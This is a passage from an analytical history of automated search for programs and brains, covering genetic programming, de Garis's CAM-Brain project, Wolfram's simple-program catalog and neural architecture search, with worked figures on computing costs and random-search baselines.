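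The organizers also raised the standard in 2026, cutting the eight criteria to four. A result must be patentable today, appear as a new result in a peer-reviewed journal, beat the latest human solution to a hard long-standing or unsolved problem, or win a regulated contest. Re-creating an old patented invention no longer counts, so Campbell's ladder would probably not qualify. The stricter rules may account for some of the fall in entries that year.

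The Humie prizes went to serious work. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) examined the 42 winners from the first ten years, 22 of which used genetic programming. Nineteen of the 42 were in engineering, including an antenna for a NASA mission. The 2008 gold medal went to a pure mathematics project in which Lee Spector and others evolved algebraic expressions that represent particular functions. Mathematicians had previously looked for these by exhaustive search, random search and a general construction that usually gave extremely long expressions. Genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or length. It therefore outperformed random search, which Friedberg's learner had failed to do.

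Genetic programming kept producing good results for two decades after Koza's group stopped counting its own, but there is little sign that the results multiplied as computing got cheaper.

### Bloat and the problem of large programs

One reason is that genetic programming tends to waste computing power. Programs often keep growing during a run after their scores have stopped improving, which is called bloat. For example, a formula might contain the term 0 × (…), where nothing inside the brackets affects the answer.

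Useless code can spread because it protects a program's working parts from crossover. If a program has ten parts and all of them matter, every crossover disturbs something important. If it gains ninety idle parts, about nine crossovers in ten will fall among those, and the offspring will more often keep their parent's score. Another explanation is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behavior. Either way, programs ten times as long take roughly ten times as long to run, which cancels more than three doublings of computing power. Users commonly limit program size or penalize length, much as Fogel, Owens and Walsh penalized their prime-predicting machines for extra states. But a limit that is too tight can exclude the solution, so the user must also judge where to set it.

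Large software presents a deeper difficulty. Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* and found that nobody evolves nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. He concluded that the problem's computational complexity prevents it. He also suggested that Darwin, had he known modern computer science, might have predicted that simulated evolution would produce things about as complex as natural evolution does. The four-step argument for the forecast makes a similar assumption, but the evidence so far is against that prediction. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, a 2013 paper on evolving computer programs, reports that evolutionary methods rival human designers in many areas but that their solutions tend to be limited in complexity.

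Genetic programming can easily evolve a filter but cannot evolve an operating system. This is because the space of working programs is very large and discrete, according to *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, and hill climbing fails where fitness changes in jumps. This is Minsky's mesa phenomenon again, and cheaper computing does little to overcome it.

The fitness function is a further obstacle. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* warns that the fitness function for a complex product may be as complicated as the software itself, since it has to cover every way people might use the product. Human programmers can manage with incomplete tests because they understand what the software is for and fill in what the tests leave out, whereas an evolutionary search has only the fitness score to guide it.

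"Nontrivial" is vague, and a defender of genetic programming could point to software repair, which won Humies gold in 2009. There the search looks for a patch to a faulty program, but as Kannappan and colleagues point out, it draws on the human knowledge in the parts that already work. Recent systems that evolve larger programs with language models don't start from scratch either, since the models have learned from human code.

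### How much the users supplied

Before the filter run began, people had chosen the components and the ways to connect them, written a circuit simulator, and turned the filter's purpose into a score. They may already have supplied the insight that the search seemed to replace.

Koza answered the part of this objection that concerns representation. He wrote that choosing a good form for the candidates often took no deep knowledge, because many of the results used the ordinary notation of each field. For lenses, the group used the format in which optical designers already write their prescriptions, which lists in order the materials and the curvature and distance of each surface. Choosing it required no knowledge of the laws of optics or of design rules of thumb. For circuits the group used components and connections, and for antennas other researchers used straight pieces of wire, placed much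 as a draftsman would draw them. Koza granted that these notations might not be the most efficient.

The evolved designs give Koza some support. His group set out to match six patented circuits and six patented lens systems, and in each set only one evolved design infringed the patent. The other ten either used the patent's principle in a different structure or solved the problem differently. If the notation had already contained the inventors' answers, the search should have copied them more often.

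This is a good reply to the charge that people had solved each problem in advance. It is less effective against the broader objection that the method depended on existing human knowledge. A field's notation reflects what its engineers have learned about which parts are worth combining, and a circuit simulator contains a working theory of circuits. Without the simulator, the group would have had to build and measure every candidate. Because the researchers chose patented inventions as targets, they also knew that a solution of manageable size existed. The experiments support a modest form of the insight claim, that a user can do without an inventor's idea if the field is already understood well enough to simulate. Koza himself listed a clear objective and good simulators among the conditions that favor the method. Circuit design met both conditions, while an attempt to evolve a mind would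 have met neither.

Leading users of evolutionary methods later moved away from the ideal of supplying as little human knowledge as possible. Koza and his co-authors had praised genetic programming for its high ratio of artificial to human intelligence, meaning how much the machine delivers relative to what people put in. Kannappan and colleagues found that many Humies winners had combined human knowledge with evolution, and they argued that this ratio was the wrong goal. They advised builders to put in as much knowledge as they can and then ask whether the machine adds something meaningful. Two of them, Spector and Moshe Sipper, had won eight Humies between them, so they had good reason to think well of the method. The system that won the 2025 gold medal closely fits their advice. Cognizant (2025), which built it, says it combines and refines solutions that human experts have designed.

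### Where genetic programming is used now

Genetic programming is still used where candidate programs are short and a computer can score them with little computation. The 2025 and 2026 Humies finalists and winners include hash functions for network hardware, tools for analyzing software, and control programs that people can read.

Symbolic regression, the task in the x² + x + 1 example, suits the method particularly well. In ordinary regression a person chooses the form of an equation and the computer fits its coefficients, whereas symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Candidate formulas are written in algebra and scored against the data, and one that is slightly wrong can still earn partial credit. People can also inspect the resulting equation, which helps to explain the method's appeal in medicine, where a project on readable models for clinical prediction won silver in 2023.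 *AutoNumerics-Zero*, a project by Esteban Real and colleagues, won gold in 2026. It used symbolic regression to discover better ways of computing mathematical functions.

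## Cellular automata in the CAM-Brain project and Wolfram's search of simple programs

Koza's group evolved circuits and lenses, which engineers already knew how to describe and simulate. Two other researchers of the same period, both working with cellular automata, expected much more from search. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist in Kyoto, planned to evolve an artificial brain. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, proposed to find useful programs by searching through the simplest possible ones.

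### How a cellular automaton works

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once by the same simple local rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three such values can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight answers. This is the rule that Wolfram numbered 110:

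| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight answers, 01101110, are the binary form of 110, which gives the rule its name. If the first row has a single 1 among 0s, the next rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the 1s keep spreading to the left. Each of the eight patterns can have either of two answers, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules of this kind.

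Cells can also have more values and more neighbors. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes a chessboard of colored squares, where an orange square turns brown if the square above it is red, the one to its right yellow, the one below it blue and the one to its left green. With thousands of such rules, de Garis could make trails of cells grow across the board and carry signals as nerve fibers do. Computer memory was cheap, so a very large board seemed affordable.

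### A billion neurons by 2001

De Garis had earlier evolved small neural networks that controlled a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy. One network made it walk straight, another made it turn left, and others detected prey or mates. Nearly every network he tried to evolve succeeded, but each one he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and about a dozen was the practical limit. The obstacle therefore looked like computing speed. In 1993 he began the CAM-Brain project at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Kyoto, with the aim of building an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. (CAM stands for cellular automata machine.)

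The project combined all three claims in the forecast. De Garis (1996) argued in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* that evolutionary methods have "complexity independence", meaning that the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant as long as the fitness scores keep rising. Engineers can therefore, he wrote, build things too complex for anyone to design.

He supported the date with a calculation based on a run with ten candidates and 100 generations, which took 4.6 days on a workstation for a network of four neurons. On CAM-8, a machine from MIT that updated 200 million cells a second, the same run would take about 50 seconds. Ten such machines would need 3.5 hours for a thousand neurons and nearly five months for a million. De Garis then assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each double every two years for eight years, for a combined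 gain of 256 times. A billion neurons would then take 19 months on ten machines, or two months on a hundred.

This calculation has two weaknesses. De Garis was writing in December 1995, so eight years of progress would have taken him to the end of 2003. With the 64-fold gain that six years would have given, ten machines would have needed more than six years for the billion neurons. More seriously, he kept the number of evaluations at 1,000 for every size of network and increased only the time per evaluation. The estimate holds only if a good network of a billion neurons is no harder to find than a good network of four neurons.

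De Garis noted that his figures left out "the necessary human thinking time". That turned out to be the largest cost.

### How the machine grew a module

In the early versions, de Garis wrote the automaton's rules by hand, and evolution controlled only the sequence of growth signals. The two-dimensional version needed 11,000 rules. By the end of 1995 he had written more than 140,000 for the three-dimensional version, and writing them had been most of the work on the project up to then.

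So many rules would not fit into fast hardware, and the group replaced them with a much simpler model. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe how it produced a module, a network of up to 1,152 neurons inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells:

1. The genetic algorithm supplies a string of about 91,000 bits. Most of them are growth instructions, six for each cell in the cube, and the rest concern the neurons.
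2. The neurons send growth signals into the blank cells around them. These cells turn into axons, which carry signals away from a neuron, or dendrites, which bring signals to it. Each cell's instruction determines whether the trail goes straight, turns, splits or stops.
3. The machine feeds streams of 0s and 1s into the finished network. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, some of which count as negative, and fires when the total passes a threshold.
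4. The machine compares the output with a target that the user has chosen, which gives the fitness score. The best modules become parents of the next generation.

A run used 30 to 100 modules and 200 to 600 generations, for up to 60,000 evaluations. Each evaluation updated 13,824 cells up to 1,000 times, so the largest run would need 829 billion cell updates, or 69 minutes on CAM-8.

Michael Korkin's company Genobyte, in Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine to do this faster. Its 72 programmable chips, which a user could rewire by loading a new string of bits, updated every cell in the cube at once. At 130 to 150 billion updates a second, the largest runs would take about six seconds, and smaller ones about one second, the figure the group advertised. In a second mode, the machine cycled through thousands of finished modules in memory quickly enough to control a robot.

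The CAM-Brain Machine was roughly 600 times as fast as CAM-8. At the pace of Moore's law, that speedup of more than nine doublings would have taken almost two decades, but special hardware provided it within a few years. Few people who have made the forecast have come so close to getting the computing power they asked for.

### The shrinking target

In 1997 de Garis, in *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, still expected to reach a billion neurons on time. By the end of that year, he also expected to have the machine, a robot kitten and the plan of a 10,000-module brain to control the kitten. By December 1998 the maximum had fallen to about 40 million neurons, in 32,768 modules of 1,152 neurons each, although de Garis and his colleagues wrote that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". In 1999 the maximum rose to 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules, according to a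 passage from the project's website that a reader posted under lostkluster's Slashdot item *CAM-Brain*.

These figures describe the machine's capacity, not a brain that anyone had assembled. Even a brain of 75 million neurons, 7.5% of the original goal, would have required 64,000 modules with useful functions and a plan for connecting them.

### What people still had to design

De Garis and Korkin left it to "brain architects" to decide which modules to evolve, what each should do, and how to connect them. They estimated that a person would need half an hour on average to think up a module's function and fitness measure. At that rate, 64,000 modules would take 32,000 hours, which they expected to occupy sixteen people for two years.

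The original goal of a billion neurons would have required about 868,000 modules. At six seconds each, the machine could evolve them all in two months. At half an hour each, people would need 434,000 hours to specify them, or about 217 people each working 1,000 hours a year for two years. Specifying a module would take 300 times as long as evolving it, so even an infinitely fast machine would have saved almost no time. De Garis and his colleagues anticipated this and wrote that the bottleneck would become "human creativity lag".

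The half hour also covers only the separate modules. In *Building Artificial Brains* (McLennan, 1999), a student paper for a course taught by Douglas Hofstadter, Sean McLennan pointed out that the group considered a single module of a thousand neurons too complex for people to design, yet expected people to design the connections among 32,000 modules. McLennan thought this was a much harder task and found it odd that nobody had considered evolving the connections too, though de Garis had mentioned the idea in 1996. One of the Slashdot commenters objected more bluntly that the breakthrough would come when people worked out the architecture of a brain, not when Moore's law made enough neurons available.

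Evolving the connections would have required a fitness function for the whole brain. For one module, the user could write down the correct output. But *Hugo de Garis*, an undated and generally admiring profile, points out that many kinds of learning can't be specified this way. For example, no list of exact outputs defines how to get along with other minds. Complexity independence lets an engineer ignore how a system works inside, but the engineer still has to know what it should do.

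### What the modules and the kitten did

The group tested its model in software before the machine was ready. It evolved one of the first modules to compute exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. After about 20 generations of 15 modules, or 300 evaluations, the best module got 240 of 256 output bits right. Most of the errors occurred because signals took time to cross the cube. An engineer can build the same function from four standard logic gates.

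A harder target, a timer that had to output thirty 0s, twenty 1s and twenty 0s, evolved to a perfect score in about 150 generations. Other modules distinguished between two rhythms of input or detected a line moving across a grid. Over 90 time steps, the motion detector produced 35 more 1s for the moving line than for random noise. It resembled cells that the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual system of cats.

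De Garis and his colleagues were surprised that strings of 91,000 bits evolved so quickly, and suggested that a great many strings solve each problem. If so, random guessing might also have solved the easier problems. They did not report a random-search baseline, which would be the best result from the same number of randomly drawn candidates. Selection probably did matter for the timer, because a random 70-bit string would match its target only once in 2^70 tries, although a network's outputs vary far less than random strings.

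The modules also had limited capacity. When the target was an arbitrary curve, the best module followed it fairly well for a while and then diverged from it. De Garis and Korkin planned to get longer behaviors by designing systems in which one module took over from another.

The robot kitten was named Robokoneko, after the Japanese words for robot, child and cat. In the 1999 talk abstract *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis called it "purely a means to show off" the artificial brain. He told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that it should be cavorting across a laboratory floor within a couple of years.

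McLennan reported that in March 1999 the kitten existed only as a simulation. Its movements exposed a problem with the whole plan. The machine could grow and test a network in a tiny fraction of a second, but only if the test compared the network's output with a known one. To find out whether a network could make a kitten walk, the group had to simulate the kitten's body in commercial software on an ordinary computer. That was so slow that they replaced the body with a simpler one made of blocks and set the starting population by hand near values they expected to work. With these changes, the modules learned to walk, veer left, bow, stretch and arch the back. *An artificial brain* described the running kitten as still about two years away.

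### How the project ended

In February 2000 De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four CAM-Brain Machines for half a million dollars. Broderick (2002), *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, is a mailing-list post that reproduces his account of what followed. The machine at first overloaded the building's power supply. It worked after a move to better premises, but Starlab had not paid for it in full, and the machine's builder switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month, and wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

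De Garis blamed the failure on Starlab's chief executive and the machine's builder, and believed that an artificial brain "could have happened in 2001/2002". He has a point that the approach never got a full trial. But neither of them was responsible for the lack of a plan for a brain, and the history of the modules gives little reason to think a brain was close. De Garis sounded much less confident in the profile, which dates from his time at Starlab. "We still haven't a clue how the brain works", he said. He thought real AI was many decades away and would have to wait for detailed brain scans, a view close to the opposite of complexity independence.

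De Garis did not give up on cheap computing, however. In *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department* (2001), he told KurzweilAI that he would continue for the 20 years he expected Moore's law to last. By 2002 he was predicting that quantum computers would make evolutionary search largely redundant, because they could process all 2^N strings of N bits at once. But processing them all does not reveal which one is best. Without structure to exploit, a quantum search still takes about 2^(N/2) steps, which is infeasible for strings of 91,000 bits.

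De Garis tried again in China from 2008. *The China-Brain Project*, a report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues on the first six months, describes a plan that, like the earlier one, called for tens of thousands of evolved modules connected by human brain architects. The team had evolved detectors for faces, shoes and mobile phones, and the shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time. But they no longer tried to evolve movement, and instead used the software that came with their robot. De Garis retired in 2010, before the project's planned end.

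### Wolfram's catalog of simple rules

De Garis set a target for each module and evolved the module toward it, whereas Wolfram preferred to see what simple programs do and then look for uses. Wolfram began running all 256 of the simplest cellular automata in the 1980s, and he extended this method to many other kinds of program in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002).

Most of the 256 rules produce a simple pattern from a single 1, such as a repeating or nested one, but a few do not. The center column of Rule 30 looks so random that Mathematica used it to generate random numbers. Rule 110 produces small structures that move through a regular background and collide. Matthew Cook, then Wolfram's research assistant, proved that this rule is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can.

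Wolfram concluded from such cases that almost all processes whose behavior is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, which he called the principle of computational equivalence. A turbulent fluid would then be as sophisticated a computation as a human brain. Wolfram also argued that many such processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the result is to run every step.

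The principle is an unproven hypothesis, and terms like "obviously simple" make it hard to test. Richard Friedberg, whose learning machine did worse than chance, helped to show that the principle must have exceptions. In 1957 he proved that some problems that no program can solve are still strictly easier than deciding whether a program will ever stop. The word "almost" in Wolfram's principle allows for such cases.

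### What Wolfram predicted about intelligence

Wolfram's claims about intelligence were more cautious than de Garis's, and he gave no dates. He held that no sharp line separates intelligence from other sophisticated computation, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from having it. He suspected that human thinking rests on fairly simple rules, and that much of it comes from retrieving similar past cases from memory. He also expected engineers to find technology increasingly by searching the space of simple programs, and to use programs that nobody would have thought to write.

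The last of these is a version of the insight claim. It holds that an engineer can find a good program without knowing how to write it, as long as they can recognize it.

Wolfram's best example was a search for the shortest axiom of Boolean logic, the logic of true and false statements. One operation, NAND, is enough to express all of it. The expression a·b, where the dot stands for NAND, is false when a and b are both true and true otherwise. Wolfram looked for a single equation from which all the laws of NAND follow, and found

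((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c.

A reader can check that the equation is at least true. If a is false, then a·b is true, so the left half becomes "not c". The right half is true, because NAND with a false input is always true. NAND of "not c" and true gives c. The case where a is true is similar.

The search space was small. Six NANDs can be nested in 132 ways, each with seven places for one of three letters, so there are 132 × 3^7 = 288,684 possible left-hand sides, or about 18 bits. A computer could reject most of them because they were false for some values or also held in systems that break the laws of logic. An automated theorem prover then derived the rest of Boolean logic from the equation above. This was a real discovery by search, and it had what such a search needs: short candidates, a quick test for rejecting bad ones, and a proof to confirm the good one.

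### Why the catalog did not contain a mind

Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as rules get larger. If the next state of each cell in a row depends on five cells instead of three, there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If it depends on seven, there are 2^128. Enumerating the larger set in the same time would take 96 more doublings of computing power, or nearly two centuries of Moore's law.

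A rule does not have to be large to be universal. Rule 110 needs only eight bits, and it can run any program given the right starting row. But to make it play chess, someone has to encode a chess program in that row, and the program is no easier to find than it would be on any other computer. Wolfram's search showed that computers are common among simple rules, but not that intelligent programs are common among the programs those computers can run, which is what the forecast requires.

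Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster, raised a related objection in a 2002 review, *Reflections on Stephen Wolfram's "A New Kind of Science"*. He argued that however long Rule 110 runs, its patterns stay at the same limited level of complexity and do not develop into insects, people or Chopin preludes. He thought that producing such things would also require an evolutionary process. The physicist Steven Weinberg complained in *Is the Universe a Computer?* (2002) that Wolfram's computer experiments had not convincingly explained any complex phenomenon in the real world.

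Kurzweil's objection seems right for a rule left to run from a simple start, but a universal rule has no such limit if someone chooses the starting row. It is still hard to tell which candidates are worth keeping. If the principle of computational equivalence is true, sophistication doesn't help the searcher choose, because nearly everything complicated has it. Irreducibility makes choosing harder, because the searcher often has to run each candidate for a long time to find out what it does.

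### Wolfram's 2024 models of learning

Wolfram returned to the subject after neural networks had succeeded by a different method. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning? Some Minimal Models* (2024), he reduced a neural network step by step to something close to a cellular automaton, in which each position in the grid could use a different rule from a small set. He then set a target, such as a pattern that dies out after a chosen number of steps, changed the rule at one position at random, and kept the change if the result was no worse.

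This simple procedure worked, and the solutions had no structure that a person could readily explain. Wolfram compared them to a wall built from irregular stones that happen to fit together, rather than from identical bricks. He thinks machine learning works because complicated behavior is so common among simple systems that training can usually find pieces that fit the task.

The essay gives some support to Wolfram's older belief that a program can be useful even if no person could have designed it. But he chose a target and scored programs by how close they came to it, rather than enumerating them as he had before. The experiments were also very small, so they illustrate how learning might work but don't show that this kind of search could produce a language model.

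### Specifying a brain and recognizing an intelligent program

Neither CAM-Brain nor Wolfram's catalog had a usable fitness function for intelligence. De Garis could score a module because he knew what its output should be, but he could not score a whole brain this way. He therefore divided the brain into parts that people could specify, which left people with tens of thousands of small design tasks. Wolfram avoided such tasks by not setting a target in advance, but he then had no way to pick an intelligent program out of the catalog.

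Turing's imitation game would be nearly useless as a fitness function for either project, even though it judges only behavior and needs no theory of the brain. Every evaluation would need a person, and almost all early candidates would fail completely, without showing which was closer to success. Faster hardware would not have changed that. It would have cut a few seconds from the half hour that each of de Garis's modules required, and each doubling of speed would have added one bit to Wolfram's search.

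## Neural architecture search and AutoML

De Garis and Wolfram had no automatic score for intelligence, but researchers training neural networks in the 2010s had one for narrower tasks, such as the share of photographs a network labels correctly. Gradient descent already set a network's weights, but people still chose its architecture, meaning the number of layers, the operation each performs and how they connect. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates that choice. It is part of AutoML, the automation of machine-learning choices such as models, settings and architectures. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022), the idea dates back to at least the late 1980s but drew wide attention only after two Google researchers took it up in 2016.

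### What Google and Clune predicted

In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced AutoML in *Making AI work for everyone* as evidence that "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". Only a small community could design them at the time, and Pichai hoped that in three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design them for their own needs. He told MIT Technology Review that the work "could accelerate the whole field" (*Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*). In a review of its Brain research team's year, Google (2018) called such automation a fundamental capability for any truly intelligent system.

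In a March 2018 keynote, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, suggested that 100 times more computing might replace machine-learning expertise. His only example was architecture search. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years of Moore's law, though Google could buy that much computing instead of waiting. In another talk, which Hart (2018) published as *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*, Dean guessed that 10,000 organizations were using machine learning in real products and that 10 million had data suited to it. He asked whether we could "get the human out of the loop" for every new problem. He added that automatic search needs a good measure of success, which de Garis had learned from difficult experience.

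The slides for Barret Zoph's talk *Neural Architecture Search and Beyond* divide the history of AI into generations. People first handcrafted a system's predictions, then its features, then its learning algorithm. In the fourth generation, which has a question mark after its name, they would "Handcraft nothing".

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made the most ambitious proposal in *AI-GAs* (2019). He described "AI-generating algorithms" that would start simple and learn how to produce general AI. They would need to learn the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the training environments. Clune argued that evolution had already proved such an algorithm possible, that learned systems keep replacing hand-designed ones, and that this approach could easily use the growing supply of computing. He expected architecture search to replace hand design "in the years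 and decades to come". He also thought, with high uncertainty, that this path was more likely than hand engineering to produce general AI first.

Clune addressed the problem of the fitness function more fully than most earlier forecasters. He borrowed an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, writing that nobody could breed intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests, because the test gives no signal until something has about a child's intelligence. Even a score that varies can lead a search into a dead end. Clune therefore wanted the algorithm to invent its own training tasks and make them harder as the learner improved, much like the graded series of problems that Minsky had asked for. But something has to score the generated tasks too, and Clune called this one of the key open questions.

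Clune's historical argument supports learning better than it supports search. His main example was computer vision, where networks that learned their own features by gradient descent, not by search, replaced hand-made detectors for edges and textures after 2012.

Rachel Thomas, who taught deep learning to programmers, criticized Google's claims in July 2018. She objected that choosing an architecture is far from the hardest part of many projects. She thought most people would do better to adjust a network already trained on similar data, which takes less data and computing than designing a new one. She also noted that Google rents out computing and so gains if people believe they need more of it. In February 2018, a month before he asked for 100 times more computing, Dean had co-authored a paper on a search method that needed about 1,000 times less computing than standard neural architecture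 search.

The last point is less damaging than it sounds, since a method that needs less computation can also make a large computer more useful. Her main argument has held up well. Pichai's deadline fell between 2020 and 2022. Developers did gain access to powerful networks, but mostly by adapting or renting ones that other people had designed and trained.

### How the early searches worked

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of others. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each evaluation went as follows:

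1. For each layer in turn, the controller chooses the height, width and number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), and which earlier layers feed into it.
2. The system builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 photographs.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 other photographs. The reward R is the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes.
4. It adjusts the controller in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log P, where b is a running average of past rewards, P is the probability the controller gave to the choices it made, and ∇ is the direction that raises this probability fastest.

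If recent networks have labeled 90% of the photographs correctly, b is about 0.73. A network that gets 95% right receives a reward of 0.86, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat every choice in that network's description. If a network scores below the average, the controller becomes less likely to repeat its choices. Bad choices in a good network get as much credit as the good ones, the same problem that caused Friedberg's learner to fail. The controller could do better partly because nearly every network in its search space learns something, so almost every trial yields a useful score.

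With 64 options per layer and 105 possible connections between layers, a 15-layer network has about 2^195 possible descriptions. Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 of these networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). A blind search of that size is likely to find a good network only if at least about one in 12,800 is good, so either the controller that proposed the networks was learning a great deal or good networks were common.

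The best network mislabeled 3.65% of the test images. The closest comparable human design, a version of DenseNet, mislabeled 3.74%, but a more refined DenseNet in the same table mislabeled only 3.46%. People also designed parts of the best network. They set the positions of two layers that shrink the image, and after the search they added 40 filters to every layer. The added filters cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%, an improvement about nine times as large as the network's margin over the comparable DenseNet.

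In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues made the search smaller. They had noticed that good human designs repeat the same motif many times, so they searched only for the motif, which they called a cell, and fixed how the cells stack. Each cell has five blocks, and for each block the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results. It picks from 13 operations, which the researchers chose because they were common in published networks. The researchers needed two kinds of cell, one that keeps the image the same size and one that halves it.

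The cells could then go into a larger network for ImageNet, a much bigger collection with 1,000 classes. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of ImageNet images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. SENet, a human design not yet formally published, also reached 82.7%, but used nearly twice as much computation as NASNet. For small networks suited to phones, the gain over human designs was larger, at 3.1 points. Small networks are probably the best case for the method, because a tight limit on computation makes the problem well defined, with many fiddly trade-offs.

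In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues searched the same space with an evolutionary algorithm. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with one random change, trained the copy, and replaced the oldest network in the population with it. Each change either replaced one operation in a cell or rerouted one connection.

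A standard genetic algorithm would remove the worst network, but this method removes the oldest, which limits the effect of luck in training. The same architecture can score higher or lower each time it is trained, and a network that scored well by luck could otherwise stay in the population and fill it with offspring. Because every network is soon removed, an architecture can last only if its copies keep scoring well when trained afresh. Real and colleagues summed up the method as "random search plus selection".

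After 20,000 evaluations, the search produced AmoebaNet-A, which classified 82.8% of ImageNet images correctly, against 82.7% for NASNet at about the same size. Real and colleagues then enlarged the network by hand to about five times its size, when they ran out of memory, and its accuracy rose to 83.9%, a record at the time. Nearly all of the improvement on NASNet therefore came from enlarging the network.

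### Why the searches became cheap

Training every candidate from scratch takes up nearly all the computing in such a search. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains all the candidates as overlapping parts. To score a candidate, the computer runs only that candidate's part of the large network, using the weights already there.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, went a step further and removed the separate candidates altogether. At each connection in a cell, the computer runs all the possible operations at once and blends their outputs. Operation o has a share of

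exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α),

where the sum runs over all the operations at that connection and each α is an adjustable number. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because a small change in α changes the network's error smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the α values as it does ordinary weights. The procedure alternates between improving the weights on one set of images and improving the α values on another. At the end, it keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the rest, and trains the resulting network afresh.

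A method described in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) lowered the cost again. The table gives the computing in GPU-days, meaning one GPU running for one day:

| Search | How it improved | GPU-days | Parameters | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A, 2017 | Reinforcement learning | 2,000 | 3.3 million | 2.65% |
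| AmoebaNet-B, 2018 | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| DARTS, 2018 | Gradient descent | A few | 3.3 million | 2.76% |
| *Four GPU Hours*, 2019 | Gradient descent | Under 0.2 | 2.5 million | 2.82% |

The computing time needed for an architecture search fell by a factor of more than 100,000 in about three years. At the pace of Moore's law, that would have taken 34 years. Newer GPUs account for some of the change, but most of it came from researchers who thought of searching for a cell, sharing weights and making the choices continuous. Dean had proposed to replace expertise with computing, but here the researchers' expertise reduced the need for computing, by far more than the factor of 100 he had in mind.

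The methods that needed the least computing also moved away from search as the earlier forecasters understood it. DARTS follows a gradient, as ordinary network training does, and it can do so because people formulated the problem so that a gradient exists.

### The random-search tests

None of this shows that the search strategy found anything that random sampling would have missed. Answering that question, which Minsky had put to Friedberg, requires a random-search baseline with the same amount of computing. The field had such baselines, but several were weak. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that one leading paper had compared its method with a single random architecture, and that the DARTS paper had used 8 random architectures on one task and 24 on another.

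Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fair computing budget. One version drew architectures at random, trained them all briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated the cycle. The other combined random choice with weight sharing. They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text on which a network has to predict the next word. Penn Treebank scores are perplexities. A perplexity of 56 means the network is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words.

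In two GPU-days, the first version of random search tried over 300 architectures on the Penn Treebank and reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better). ENAS, a weight-sharing method from a paper Dean co-wrote, had reported 56.3, and DARTS 55.7. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, better than any earlier search method. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS and 2.76% for DARTS.

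Li and Talwalkar then repeated their own best experiment with different random starting points and got 56.5, a point worse. With that much variation, the 0.2-point difference between random search and DARTS doesn't show which is better. They also checked 12 recent papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

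Human designs did well in the same comparison. Zoph and Le's search had found a cell that scored 62.4 on this task, beating the previous record by 3.6 points. Within a few years, researchers lowered the score to 57.3 with the LSTM, a cell people designed in 1997, by training it more carefully. A better output layer lowered it further to 54.4, better than every automatically designed cell in the table, although those cells would probably have gained from the new layer too.

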